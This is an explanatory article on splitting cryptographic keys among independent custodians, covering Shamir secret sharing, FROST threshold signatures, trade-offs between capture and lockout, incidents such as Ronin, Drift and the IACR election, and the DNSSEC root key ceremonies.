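# Independent multi-party custody of cryptographic keys and its legal exposure

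## What does it mean to put a key in several independent hands?

A cryptographic key is a long secret number that lets its holder read protected data or put a digital signature on a file. Anyone who copies the number has the same power as its owner, so most organisations let as few people as possible near it. Independent multi-party custody instead divides control among several people or organisations, none of whom answers to the others. Each holds a piece of the key or a credential for using it, and the key cannot be used until enough of them act together. Cryptographers have had methods for dividing a key since 1979, and the US standards agency, NIST, has called for public submissions of modern ones, which it describes as distributing trust over the creation, storage and use of keys. A form of shared custody protects the root of the domain name system, the directory that turns internet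 names into addresses. Source-code escrow, an older and related legal arrangement, protects customers whose software supplier might fail. Whether outside keyholders could also control changes to an AI system's safeguards is a newer and much less settled question.

An imaginary company makes accounting software for 40,000 small firms and sends them an update every month. Each installed copy accepts an update only if it is signed with the company's key. For years the key sat on one laptop in the development office, and anyone who stole the laptop or bribed the engineer who used it could have put any program on 40,000 computers. So the company divides the key into five pieces and gives them to its auditor, a university lecturer in computer science, a lawyer in a neighbouring country, the security chief of its largest customer, and an engineer who retired from the company two years ago. Any three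 of them can sign an update together.

Each of the five is a custodian, each piece is a share, and the rule that any three suffice is a threshold, written 3-of-5. Two custodians who pool their shares learn nothing about the key. As Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev explain in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (2019), three custodians can use the key without rebuilding it, because each can compute part of a signature from their own share and software can join the parts. Many working systems instead give each custodian a separate, complete key, and the receiving software counts the signatures.

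### Decrypting, signing and checking

The keys discussed here come in pairs, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. In some pairs, the private key decrypts what others encrypt with the public key. In others, the private key signs files, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved that exact file. It does not show that the file is safe or that the signer understood it.

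The harm from misuse depends on whether the key decrypts or signs. If three custodians decrypt a medical archive for the wrong person, replacing the key won't undo the disclosure. A forged signature causes harm only when somebody relies on it, so there may be time to warn people and replace the key.

The accounting company's scheme depends on a few lines of code in the installed program that check each update against its signature. That code is the verifier, meaning the software (or sometimes the person) that checks a signature and does not proceed without a valid one. If a programmer leaves the check out, a thief with no shares of the key can send an unsigned update and the program will accept it, however carefully the five custodians examine and sign the real ones.

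Something close to this happened to Notepad++, a free text editor. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), a bulletin from the security team of the French research network, reproduces the developer's own statements. Attackers broke into the company that hosted the project's website and, from June 2025 until perhaps as late as 2 December, redirected selected users' update requests to their own servers. The developer signed the installers with a certificate from a commercial authority from version 8.8.7, but the updater began checking the signature and certificate of its downloads, and aborting if the check failed, only with version 8.8.9, released on 9 December. The developer has since begun to sign the file that tells the updater what to fetch, and planned to enforce that check from version 8.9.2. This extra step is sensible because a check on the installer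 alone would presumably pass an old, genuinely signed version with known holes.

In the invented case, the company writes the verifier, so it could put a new installer on its website with a different public key without involving its five custodians. Custody constrains a company only to the extent that someone else controls the verifier, or at least inspects it.

Custodians can keep a key in a hardware security module (HSM) instead of on an ordinary computer. NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* defines an HSM as a physical device that safeguards keys and does the cryptographic work itself. The key stays inside a tamper-resistant case and the device returns only signatures, so a thief who breaks into the computer next to it finds no key to copy. But an HSM cannot judge whether a request is legitimate, so someone with the right login can get valid signatures for as long as the login works,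 without ever seeing the key. One way to reduce this risk is to leave the whole key inside the HSM and set the device to work only when several people present their smart cards.

### Three jobs for a custodian

"Holding a key" can mean any of three tasks, and a person may do one well and another badly.

Keeping a secret takes very little judgment. The custodian must not lose the share, copy it carelessly or show it to anyone. Approving an action requires much more of the custodian, who must know what is being requested, have grounds for refusing it, and be reachable when a repair is urgent. A gate is an arrangement in which an action cannot take effect until the required custodians approve it with their shares. The lawyer in the invented case cannot read source code, but she can confirm that an independent laboratory has tested the update and that the fingerprint of the file on her screen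 (a short number computed from its contents) matches the one in the laboratory's report. Without a report, she is only keeping a secret, even if her contract calls it approval.

The third job is returning a deposit. A custodian holds something valuable and hands it over when an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. The hard part is deciding whether the event has occurred, usually while the two sides disagree.

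Real arrangements combine these jobs. Threshold signing is a form of approval, but it depends on secrecy, because anyone who steals a share can use it to approve in the custodian's place. Source-code escrow is almost entirely deposit, though the agent must keep the code confidential while holding it. The key ceremonies for the domain name root, which IANA administers, lean towards approval and witness. Outside volunteers take part in creating and using the key at the top of DNSSEC, the system of signatures that protects domain names. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* says they are invited to improve confidence in the system among the wider internet community.

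### Colleagues and outsiders

A company can require two people to approve an action without involving any outsider, and many do. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends this practice for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying advanced AI models, and compares it to a vault that needs two people with two keys. In this design, which Anthropic calls multi-party authorization, nobody has standing access to critical systems. Employees must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic's later *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists two-party authorization for access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, among more than 100 security controls.

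Such a rule is fast, the second person understands the request, and, as Anthropic notes, even a young laboratory without large resources can adopt it. It protects the company against a thief with one stolen password and against a single dishonest employee. It does not protect against a decision by the company itself, because the company employs both people, can instruct them to approve, and can replace either one who declines. Outsiders whom the company cannot dismiss are slower and know less about the systems, so a company would use them only if it wanted, or had to offer, a check on its own management.

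"Outsider" is a loose word, however, and the five custodians of the accounting company show how loose. Four questions test it.

A custodian's independence depends partly on who can appoint and remove them. If the company can drop any of the five at a month's notice, it can replace three who refuse. Brandão and colleagues also ask who decides and enforces the list of participants, and describe the Sybil attack, in which a single party poses as several and so defeats any threshold. The root key volunteers are fairly independent in this respect, though not completely. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* excludes anyone from the three organisations involved in managing the root zone (PTI, ICANN and Verisign), but IANA itself evaluates the applicants.

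The company pays the auditor fees every year, and the retired engineer may draw a company pension. The root volunteers are unpaid, although IANA covers their airfare and accommodation and adds a stipend for incidental costs, according to its *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives*. Such sums are unlikely to influence anyone's vote.

Custodians' independence depends partly on whose law binds them. Four of the five live in the company's own country, so one court can reach all four, and any three of them are enough to sign. The lawyer abroad adds almost no legal independence, which is easy to miss when a brochure advertises "custodians in two countries".

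Custodians' independence depends partly on whose buildings and equipment they use. If the company gives five custodians identical laptops, a single flaw may expose all five shares. Brandão and colleagues list location, vendor, operating system and access control among the things that can differ between the parts of a threshold scheme, and ask whether a compromise of one part is likely to be independent of a compromise of the others.

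### Capture and lockout

Custody can fail through capture or lockout. Capture happens when an outsider, or a group of custodians acting improperly, gains control of enough shares to meet the threshold. Lockout happens when too few custodians remain able or willing to act, so nobody can use the key. According to Brandão and colleagues, a signature scheme that needs k of n parties tolerates k−1 exposed shares and, at best, n−k lost ones. The accounting company can therefore survive two thefts and two losses. Raising its threshold to five would let it survive four thefts but no losses. People notice lockout the next time they try to sign, while a thief can copy three shares and leave no trace until a forged update appears.

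In March 2022, an attacker captured Ronin, a blockchain network built for an online game. Nine validators, each with its own key, guarded the bridge that moved funds in and out, and a withdrawal needed five of them. Sky Mavis, the company behind the network, ran four of the nine. *Back to Building*, the company's account of the theft, reports that a phishing attack on one employee led to the loss of all four. The fifth belonged to a separate body, the Axie DAO, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a period of heavy traffic in November 2021. The practice stopped in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital token tied to the dollar, and Sky Mavis noticed six days later. The nine keys gave roughly the protection of one company's network, so the arrangement failed the tests of equipment and control well before the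 attack.

A thief can also deceive the people who hold the keys instead of stealing the keys themselves. Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, gave control of its platform to a council of five, any two of whom could approve a change. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes how North Korean operatives posed as a trading firm from autumn 2025, met Drift's staff at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own. They then got two council members to sign transactions in advance without understanding that these handed over administrative control. On 1 April 2026 the attackers used that control to take about $285 million within minutes. The signatures were valid, so no verifier would have rejected them. The firm recommends a majority threshold and a delay of 24 to 72 hours between approval and execution. The delay looks like the better remedy,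 since it would have given the other three members time to ask what their colleagues had signed.

Key holders can be locked out without any attack. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, could not count the votes in its election. According to its announcement, reproduced in Gutmann (2025), *When your security is too secure*, three trustees each held a portion of the key, decryption required all three, and one had irretrievably lost his. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* identifies him as Moti Yung. The society had evidently feared collusion between two trustees more than locking itself out, as heise online's *WTF* observes. It ran the election again and moved to a threshold of two out of three.

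A hostile custodian can also delay signing by contributing a false partial signature. The verifier rejects the result and the custodians have to start again, possibly without knowing who was responsible. If three of the five custodians refuse to sign an update they think is dangerous, the safeguard has worked, but the verifier gets no valid signature, just as if they had lost their shares. For such refusals to be respected, the custodians have to record their reasons somewhere.

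Courts can bring about either failure. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents, things or testimony, with penalties for refusal, though the recipient can ask a court to narrow it or set it aside. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Disobeying such an order is contempt of court, which a judge may punish with fines or prison, sometimes until the person complies. A gag order forbids the recipient to tell others about a demand, so the lecturer might not learn that the auditor and the retired engineer have already surrendered their shares. The law may also treat an order to hand over a share differently from an order to sign with it, known as compelled signing. A government that obtained three shares or three signatures through such orders would control the accounting company's updates, and an injunction that forbade three of the five holders to sign would stop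 the updates.

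## How is a key split, and how many holders should have to agree?

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys, one for every group of five that leaves them out. Shamir replaced the locks with a method based on school algebra that gives each person a single number. Many threshold systems still use this method.

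### Thirteen in five pieces

Shamir's method encodes the key in a curve and gives each custodian one point on it. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so the choice of curve sets how many custodians must combine their points to recover the key.

Suppose the key is 13 and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. Whoever splits the key, known as the dealer, picks two more numbers at random, here 10 and 2, and writes

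f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x²

The dealer calculates f(x) for x = 1 to 5 and keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 17, a prime number larger than the key. For example, f(1) is 25, which leaves a remainder of 8. The five shares are 8, 7, 10, 0 and 11. The key is the value at x = 0, which no custodian receives.

Now custodians 1, 3 and 5 want the key back. Each multiplies their share by a number that depends only on who has turned up. For custodian 1 that multiplier is (3 × 5) / ((3 − 1) × (5 − 1)), or 15/8. In arithmetic with remainders, dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 15, because 8 × 15 = 120 leaves 1 after division by 17. So the multiplier is 15 × 15 = 225, which leaves 4. The same rule gives 3 for custodian 3 and 11 for custodian 5. Then

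4 × 8 + 3 × 10 + 11 × 11 = 183 = 10 × 17 + 13

and the remainder is the key.

If only custodians 1 and 3 turn up, they can calculate 4 × 8 + 3 × 10 = 62, which leaves 11 after division by 17. The key is 11 plus 11 times the missing share, again keeping only the remainder. If the missing share is 0, the key is 11; if it is 1, the key is 5; if it is 2, the key is 16. Each of the 17 possible shares gives a different key, and all 17 are equally likely, so the two custodians have learned nothing about the key. No amount of computing power changes this, whereas most cryptography only makes an attacker's calculation too long to finish. Real systems do the same arithmetic with primes of more than seventy digits.

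The threshold is the number of shares needed, which equals the number of people only if each person holds one share. Shamir pointed out that a company could give its president three shares, each vice-president two and every other executive one. With a threshold of three, the president could then sign alone. That may be what a company wants for its cheques, but it would be a weakness in an arrangement meant to check the company. Anyone assessing a "3-of-5" scheme therefore needs to know how many people or organisations hold the five shares.

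### When the key is whole

In Shamir's example, a machine signs a company's cheques. It accepts any three executives' magnetic cards, makes a temporary copy of the key, signs, and destroys the copy. Shamir argued that the machine needs no protection against inspection, because it stores no secret between uses. But a thief who alters its software can save the copy the next time the machine signs. The thief can then sign without any cards, even under a 3-of-5 scheme, and the custodians have no way of noticing.

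The key is also whole when the dealer creates it. The dealer knows the key and all five shares and can keep any of them. If a company splits its own key among outsiders to bind itself, the outsiders have only the company's word that it deleted the original. Plain secret sharing suits a backup that the custodians hope never to rebuild. For a key that signs something every month, cryptographers have found ways to create the key and sign with it without ever having it whole in one place.

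### Checking a share, and doing without the dealer

A careless or dishonest dealer can send a custodian a wrong number, and the custodian would find out only when an attempt to rebuild the key failed. Verifiable secret sharing lets each custodian check the number when it arrives. The dealer publishes disguised versions of the three numbers in the formula, made with a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse at full size.

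The small example still works. Take powers of 9 and keep the remainder after dividing by 103. The dealer disguises 13, 10 and 2 as 9¹³, 9¹⁰ and 9², which leave 93, 76 and 81, and publishes those. Custodian 2, who received the share 7, works out 9⁷ and gets 61. Then she combines the published numbers as 93 × 76² × 81⁴, where the exponents 2 and 4 are her own position and its square. That also leaves 61, so her share lies on the same curve as everybody else's. Had the dealer sent her 6, she would have got 64 and known at once. (With numbers this small anyone could undo the disguise by trying all 17 powers.)

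Once custodians can check shares, they can create a key without a dealer, which is called distributed key generation. Each of the five makes up a curve with a random number at x = 0 and acts as dealer for it. Custodian 1 sends custodian 2 the value of her curve at x = 2, custodian 3 the value at x = 3, and so on, and publishes the disguised numbers so that everyone can check what they received. Each custodian's share is the sum of the five values they hold, including the one from their own curve.

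The key is the sum of the five hidden starting numbers, reduced to its remainder after division by 17. If the numbers are 4, 9, 1, 11 and 5, they add up to 30, so the key is 13. Nobody calculates this sum, because nobody knows more than one of the numbers. The custodians can still compute the public key by multiplying the disguised starting numbers together, which gives 93, the disguised form of 13. A verifier needs only the public key. Real protocols also make each custodian prove that they know their own starting number. Otherwise the last to publish could choose a disguised value that cancels out the others' and leaves a key that they alone control.

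### Signing in two rounds

FROST, a threshold signature method, lets custodians sign without rebuilding the key, which would undo most of the benefit of distributed key generation. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, specifies the signing protocol.

FROST produces a kind of signature named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. A lone signer makes one by picking a random number for that signature only, called a nonce, and disguising it as above. A standard scrambling function turns the disguised nonce, the public key and the file into a number called the challenge. The signature consists of the disguised nonce together with

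nonce + challenge × key

Anyone with the public key can check that sum without seeing the secret values in it. The sum uses only addition and multiplication, and Shamir's formula for rebuilding the key is also a sum of shares times multipliers, so custodians can each compute a part and add the parts.

In the first round, each of the three custodians who will sign draws fresh nonces and sends disguised versions to a coordinator, who may be one of them or a server. The coordinator circulates the disguised nonces with the file. In the second round, each custodian computes the challenge and returns a partial signature, which is their nonce plus the product of the challenge, their multiplier and their share.

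Suppose custodians 1, 3 and 5 draw the nonces 5, 9 and 6, and the challenge is 7. Custodian 1 computes 5 + 7 × 4 × 8 = 229 and returns the remainder after division by 17, which is 8. Custodian 3 returns 15 and custodian 5 returns 3. The coordinator adds the three to get 26, which leaves 9 after division by 17. A lone signer with the key 13 and the nonce 20 (the sum of the three nonces) would have computed 20 + 7 × 13 = 111, which also leaves 9. The signature is the same, but the key never appeared on any machine. The coordinator also learned no share, because each partial signature includes a nonce it doesn't know. The real protocol gives each custodian two nonces per signature and ties them to the file and the group of signers, to defeat a forger who runs many signing sessions at once.

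FROST also lets the coordinator identify a custodian who spoils a signature with a false contribution. The coordinator can test each partial signature separately against disguised versions of the share and nonces that produced it.

A custodian who uses a nonce twice can reveal her share of the key. Suppose custodian 1 uses the nonce 5 again for a signature whose challenge is 2. She returns 5 + 2 × 4 × 8 = 69, which leaves a remainder of 1. Anyone who has both partial signatures can subtract them to cancel the nonce. The result, 8 − 1 = 7, must equal five times her weighted share, which gives away her share, 8. Some single-signer systems prevent repeats by deriving the nonce from the key and the file, so the same file always has the same nonce. With several signers this is dangerous, because a malicious custodian can ask for the same file to be signed twice and change only their own nonce,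 which changes the challenge but not the honest custodians' nonces. Goldberg and Wood (2022), in *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST*, an earlier draft of the same specification, explain that FROST signing is deliberately not deterministic because one malicious participant would otherwise be enough for a key-recovery attack. A custodian such as the lawyer in the invented accounting company should therefore keep her share on a device with a sound source of random numbers, and never restore that device from a backup that still contains unused nonces.

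### Making stolen shares useless

A thief who copies one share of a 3-of-5 key this year and another next year needs only one more to recover the key. In 1979, Shamir proposed changing the shares without changing the key. The key is the curve's value at x = 0, so custodians can switch to a different curve with the same value there and get five new shares.

The custodians can refresh their shares without a dealer. They jointly generate a random curve whose value at x = 0 is zero, as they did for the key, and each adds their value on that curve to their share. If the curve is x + 5x², the shares 8, 7, 10, 0 and 11 become 14, 12, 7, 16 and 5. Custodians 1, 3 and 5 still recover the key, because 4 × 14 + 3 × 7 + 11 × 5 = 132, which leaves 13 when divided by 17. But a thief who took shares 1 and 3 before the change and share 5 afterwards gets 4 × 8 + 3 × 10 + 11 × 5 = 117, which leaves 15, the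 wrong key.

The public key also stays the same, so nobody has to update the verifiers. The accounting company could refresh its shares every quarter without its 40,000 customers noticing.

Refresh works only if the custodians erase their old shares, because the key itself doesn't change and three old shares can still rebuild it. Shamir made the same point about an executive who leaves a company, whose piece is deleted only once even the executive can't access it. If three former custodians each kept their old share, the remedy is to create a new key and go to the trouble of getting its public key into every verifier. The same problem arises when a group raises its threshold from two to three by issuing new shares, since any two members who kept their old ones can still rebuild the key.

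### Who signed?

Secret sharing provides no way to detect that three custodians have colluded. They can combine their shares to rebuild the key while the other two still hold valid shares. Because three points fix the whole curve, they can also calculate the other two shares, which are 7 for custodian 2 and 0 for custodian 4. With those shares they can forge partial signatures, so the group's signing records may contain convincing evidence against the two custodians who did not take part.

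According to *FROST Threshold Signatures*, an interactive guide, a FROST signature is indistinguishable from an ordinary Schnorr signature. Cryptographers call such a threshold signature private because an outsider, such as an investigator, cannot tell which custodians took part. The outsider also cannot tell whether there were any custodians. A company that secretly kept a whole copy of the key could sign alone, and its customers would see exactly what they see when three of five people have approved. With private signatures, trust in the arrangement therefore depends on how the custodians generated the key, and witnesses to the key generation are more useful than any later check of the signature.

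An accountable threshold signature identifies the custodians whose keys produced it. In the simplest version, each custodian has a separate, complete key, and the verifier checks signatures against a list of five public keys. Three colluding custodians can then sign only as themselves. Intermediate designs hide the signers' identities from the public but let the holder of a special tracing key work out who signed.

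This accountability has drawbacks. A verifier that counts signatures must store the list of custodians, so replacing the retired engineer means updating the verifier in all 40,000 copies. Some verifiers accept only one signature in a standard format, and some are built into hardware that nobody can change. A public list of signers also shows an angry customer or government whom to pursue. But when the outsiders' role is to check a company's management, separate keys seem like the better default, because the customer can see the approvals instead of trusting that they happened.

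Even an accountable signature shows only which keys were used, so if someone steals a custodian's key and signs with it, the signature will point to the innocent custodian. Decryption requires no signature, so colluders who hold enough shares of a decryption key can read an archive and leave nothing that could be traced to them.

### Choosing the numbers

If a key is split among n custodians and any t of them can use it, an attacker must compromise t custodians to capture the key, and losing n − t + 1 shares locks everyone out. If each custodian has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance that exactly k fail is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k custodians from n.

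In a 3-of-5 arrangement where an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising any given custodian, the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. The chance of four or five being compromised adds 0.003%, so the attacker has about a 0.12% chance of capturing the key. The table gives the same calculation for other arrangements, with a separate 5% chance that each custodian loses their share.

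| Arrangement | Chance of capture | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| One person, whole key | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

The risks of theft and lockout are equal when n, the number of holders, is one less than twice t, the number who must agree. Shamir recommended this proportion. Requiring every holder to agree makes theft very hard, but it makes lockout more likely than if one person had kept the whole key.

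The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which could not count its votes in 2025, had a 3-of-3 arrangement, with the three members of its election committee as trustees. The election was for three directorships and four offices, including the presidency, and voting was scheduled from 13 October to 14 November (IACR, 2025). The society used Helios, an online voting system that adds up encrypted ballots without opening them, so the trustees need to decrypt only the totals.

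After Moti Yung lost his key, the election's public page showed that two trustees had uploaded their part of the decryption and the third had not. On 21 November, IACR voided the election and opened a new one, to run until 20 December with the same candidates and electoral roll (IACR, 2025). Besides the lower threshold, it promised a written procedure for trustees to follow before and during the vote. Yung resigned as trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the outgoing president, replaced him. A copy of IACR's board page lists Allison Bishop as president for 2026–2028, so the repeat election evidently produced a result.

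The society may have chosen 3-of-3 partly because of its software. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), a podcast with a specialist in voting systems, the speakers said that Helios did not support decryption by two trustees out of three, although they believed that modified versions did. But in its announcement the society also defended 3-of-3, saying that no two trustees could collude to learn the outcome or read individual votes. Under 2-of-3, two trustees can do both, and because decryption leaves no signature, nobody would know. On the table's assumptions, switching to 2-of-3 cut the risk of lockout from 14% to 0.7% and raised the risk of capture from about 0.01% to 0.7%. A commenter on Schneier on Security argued for 3-of-5, which would have tolerated two lost keys while still preventing any two trustees from decrypting on their own.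 It would probably have required a larger election committee, because the committee's members are the trustees.

For an election, lockout means a month's delay and some embarrassment. For an encrypted archive with no other copy, the loss is permanent. For a signing key, lockout means getting a new public key to every verifier. An organisation most worried about lockout should add custodians before it lowers the threshold. Going from 3-of-3 to 3-of-5 cuts the risk of lockout to about a hundredth of what it was. A thief must still reach three people, but has five to choose from.

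Custodians probably lose shares more often than thieves steal them. Suppose each custodian has a 10% chance of losing their share and a 1% chance of compromise. The chance of losing the key or having it stolen is then about 0.9% for 3-of-5 and 0.15% for 2-of-5. This seems to favour the lower threshold, but the calculation assumes theft is random, whereas a real attacker studies all five people and starts with the most trusting. At Drift, the attackers needed to fool only two of the five council members.

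If the absence of a given number of holders would cause a lockout, the same number can block an action by refusing to agree. With five holders, it takes three to block an action if the threshold is three, and two if the threshold is four. A company that wants to show it can't push a change past its outside custodians would do better with 4-of-5, but it would have to accept that two holders on holiday can delay an urgent repair.

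The risk of capture grows over time unless the custodians refresh the shares. If each share has a 5% risk of compromise per year and is never refreshed, a thief has a 23% chance of holding any given share after five years, and the chance of capture under 3-of-5 rises to 8%. If the custodians refresh the shares every year and destroy the old ones, the thief must get three within a single year, and the chance of capture over five years is about 0.6%. Regular test signatures reduce the risk of lockout, because they reveal a lost share while enough others remain to replace it. In the IACR's case, a trial decryption would have caught the problem only if Yung lost his key before the vote began.

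These figures depend mostly on the assumption that the holders are independent. Ronin required five keys out of nine. If each key had a 5% chance of compromise and the nine holders were truly separate, the chance of an attacker getting enough keys would have been about 0.003%. But one company ran four of the keys. If those four were compromised together, an attacker would need only one of the remaining five, and the chance would be 1.1%, more than 300 times higher. That company could also sign on behalf of a fifth holder, so the real figure was nearer the 5% of a single key. A state that can give orders to every custodian is an extreme case of the same problem.

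Even a small common risk can outweigh all the others. If a shared flaw, such as a fault in identical laptops, has a 1% chance of exposing three of five shares at once, the chance of capture under 3-of-5 rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Adding more custodians with the same laptops would barely reduce that chance.

### Where the standards stand

As of late 2026, there is no finished US standard for threshold signatures. RFC 9591 is an informational document from a research group of the Internet Research Task Force, not from the sister body that sets internet standards. NIST's notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been in draft since August 2022.

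NIST published the final version of its call for threshold schemes in January 2026. Teams first preview what they intend to submit, and only teams that took part in the previews can later submit full packages. By mid-October 2026 NIST had held three rounds of previews, with 26, 10 and 24 written proposals. The first round included FROST. Each full package must contain a technical specification, open-source code, a report on performance tests and notes on patents. NIST had yet to confirm the package deadlines, and planned to do so after the last preview talks. Public analysis comes next, followed by a report that NIST says may include recommendations for future processes. A threshold standard from NIST therefore looks several years off.

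Many of the proposals address a weakness that FROST shares with most signatures now in use. A large quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one without involving any custodian. At least three proposals, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, describe threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature method that NIST has standardised to resist such machines. Anyone who builds a verifier into hardware that must last for decades has reason to wait for that work, or to use separate ML-DSA keys and count the signatures, which requires no new cryptography.

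## How do the DNSSEC root key ceremonies work, and can the volunteers refuse?

Outside volunteers have served as custodians of the domain name system's root key since 2010. The complete key is stored in HSMs at two sites in the United States, and no volunteer holds a piece of it. The volunteers hold metal keys to small boxes containing the smart cards that activate the HSMs.

When someone types a web address, a computer called a resolver, usually run by an internet provider or an employer, looks up the matching numerical address. The domain name system was designed without a way for resolvers to recognise a forged answer, so an attacker could use one to send a bank's customers to a copy of its website. DNSSEC adds signatures that let a resolver check that an answer came from the right source and was not altered. *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing*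 (2008), from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that DNSSEC does not hide lookups or protect a server from a flood of traffic. The signatures form a chain. The root zone lists the top-level domains, such as .org and .uk, with fingerprints of their keys, and each of those domains lists fingerprints for the names below it. No higher zone exists to list a fingerprint for the root's key, so every resolver that checks signatures needs its own copy of the root's public key, called the trust anchor.

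The root has two keys. Verisign, an American company, compiles the root zone and signs its records with the zone signing key (ZSK). The key signing key (KSK) signs only the list of the root's own public keys, which tells resolvers which ZSK to accept. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, runs the KSK through its subsidiary PTI, which performs the IANA functions. A thief with the ZSK could forge root records until Verisign next changed the key, which it does every three months. If the KSK were stolen, the thief could approve their own ZSK, and every resolver would need a new trust anchor. The resolvers that check these signatures belong to providers and companies that ICANN does not control, whereas an AI developer would probably check signatures on its own machines.

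### A ceremony from request to audit

Four times a year, IANA staff and volunteers meet to use the KSK, alternating between El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Verisign starts the process a month or two earlier with a key signing request, a file of the public keys it wants to use in the next quarter. The file divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, according to *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, a CircleID article by Duane Wessels of Verisign. Each slot gets its own signature, valid for 21 days, so neighbouring signatures overlap and a small delay does no harm.

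Nobody can reach the key alone. Kim Davies, the ICANN executive in charge of the IANA functions, listed the barriers in *Managing the trust anchor of the DNS against adversity* (2020). An access manager at another location must let people into the ceremony room. The ceremony administrator, who runs the proceedings, and an internal witness must open the safe room together. That room contains two safes fitted with seismic and other sensors. A safe security controller opens the one with the HSMs. The other contains the volunteers' deposit boxes. Each box needs two keys, the volunteer's and the administrator's, according to a message quoted in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Kisteleki, 2020). After each ceremony, the smart card goes back in the box and the volunteer takes the metal key home.

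Staff start a laptop from a DVD, so that it carries over no software from earlier sessions, and connect it to the HSM. Neither machine is on a network. The HSM becomes operational after it reads three volunteers' cards. Staff then plug in a USB stick with Verisign's request. The signing program checks the file and displays its dates and key numbers, along with a fingerprint of the whole file as 32 English words, so that people can compare it by ear. The fingerprint of one 2022 request began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". A Verisign representative, who has shown identification and proof of employment, reads the words aloud from the company's own copy while the volunteers follow on the screen. If the two lists match, the administrator tells the program to sign.

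Any attentive person can do this check, and it would catch a substituted file. It does not cover the contents of the root zone, which Verisign signs throughout the quarter with its own key, the ZSK, and which the volunteers never see. Lamb (2008), arguing ICANN's case to network operators, said that whoever holds the ZSK can sign anything. Lawsuits and government requests aimed at the root usually concern its contents, such as who runs a country's domain, so they don't involve the volunteers.

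The signatures go onto another USB stick, and IANA normally sends them to Verisign the next day. Verisign then has everything it needs for the following quarter.

Staff follow a script that lists every step, and a witness initials each step and notes the time. IANA broadcasts the ceremony live and publishes the record. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026), which covers the ceremony of 11 February 2026, includes the original and annotated scripts, footage from three audit cameras, the laptop's operating system with its fingerprint, and the logs of the laptop, the signing program and the HSM. Davies admitted that ceremonies rarely follow the script exactly. The administrator may improvise as long as staff document the change to the participants' satisfaction.

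An outside firm audits the operation every year. In 2026, IANA announced its sixteenth consecutive KSK audit without exceptions, covering the period to 30 November 2025. A clean audit shows that IANA followed its own rules, so the audit's value depends on what those rules allow.

### What the rules allow

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), dated 3 October, sets the current rules. It creates two kinds of volunteer, both called trusted community representatives.

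Crypto officers are the volunteers with deposit boxes. Each site has its own seven, according to slides by Ondřej Filip of the Czech domain registry. Any three of the seven can activate an HSM, and at least three must stay in the room while it is on.

Seven other volunteers, the recovery key share holders, protect the backup. IANA keeps encrypted copies of the KSK in the equipment safes, on smart cards or special backup HSMs. It has split the key that decrypts them into shares, any five of which can rebuild it. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. Five dishonest holders could rebuild the decryption key, but they would still have to get the encrypted copies out of a guarded safe. IANA would need the holders only after a disaster, for instance if both HSMs at a site lost their contents.

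Nobody from ICANN, PTI or Verisign can serve as either kind of volunteer, and the volunteers must come from separate organisations. On paper this is a strong rule because it denies the operator even one friendly vote, but three other provisions weaken it considerably.

Crypto officers are custodians only in a limited sense. First, everything needed to activate the HSMs, including the officers' cards, must stay inside each facility. ICANN therefore has each officer's card in its building, and the officer holds one of the two keys to the box that contains it. Second, every card must have the PIN 11223344, which IANA publishes in the policy. The common PIN presumably prevents anyone from blocking a ceremony by forgetting theirs, but it leaves the card with no protection beyond its box. Third, the recovery procedures must include emergency measures for a ceremony at which too few volunteers are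 available.

The policy also limits how far ahead staff may sign. A signature may last no more than 21 days and may not expire more than 180 days in the future. Without this rule, staff could build up a large stock of signatures and would not need the volunteers until it ran out. Under disaster recovery, staff may exceed the limit if they reasonably doubt that they can hold the next ceremony on time. The managements of both PTI and Verisign must agree, and PTI must keep the extra signatures locked away until they fall within the normal period.

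### Three plans for sharing the root key

Several people had proposed a stronger role for outsiders before the root was signed. At that time the US Commerce Department authorised every change to the root zone, and other countries objected to the prospect of the US government also holding the master key.

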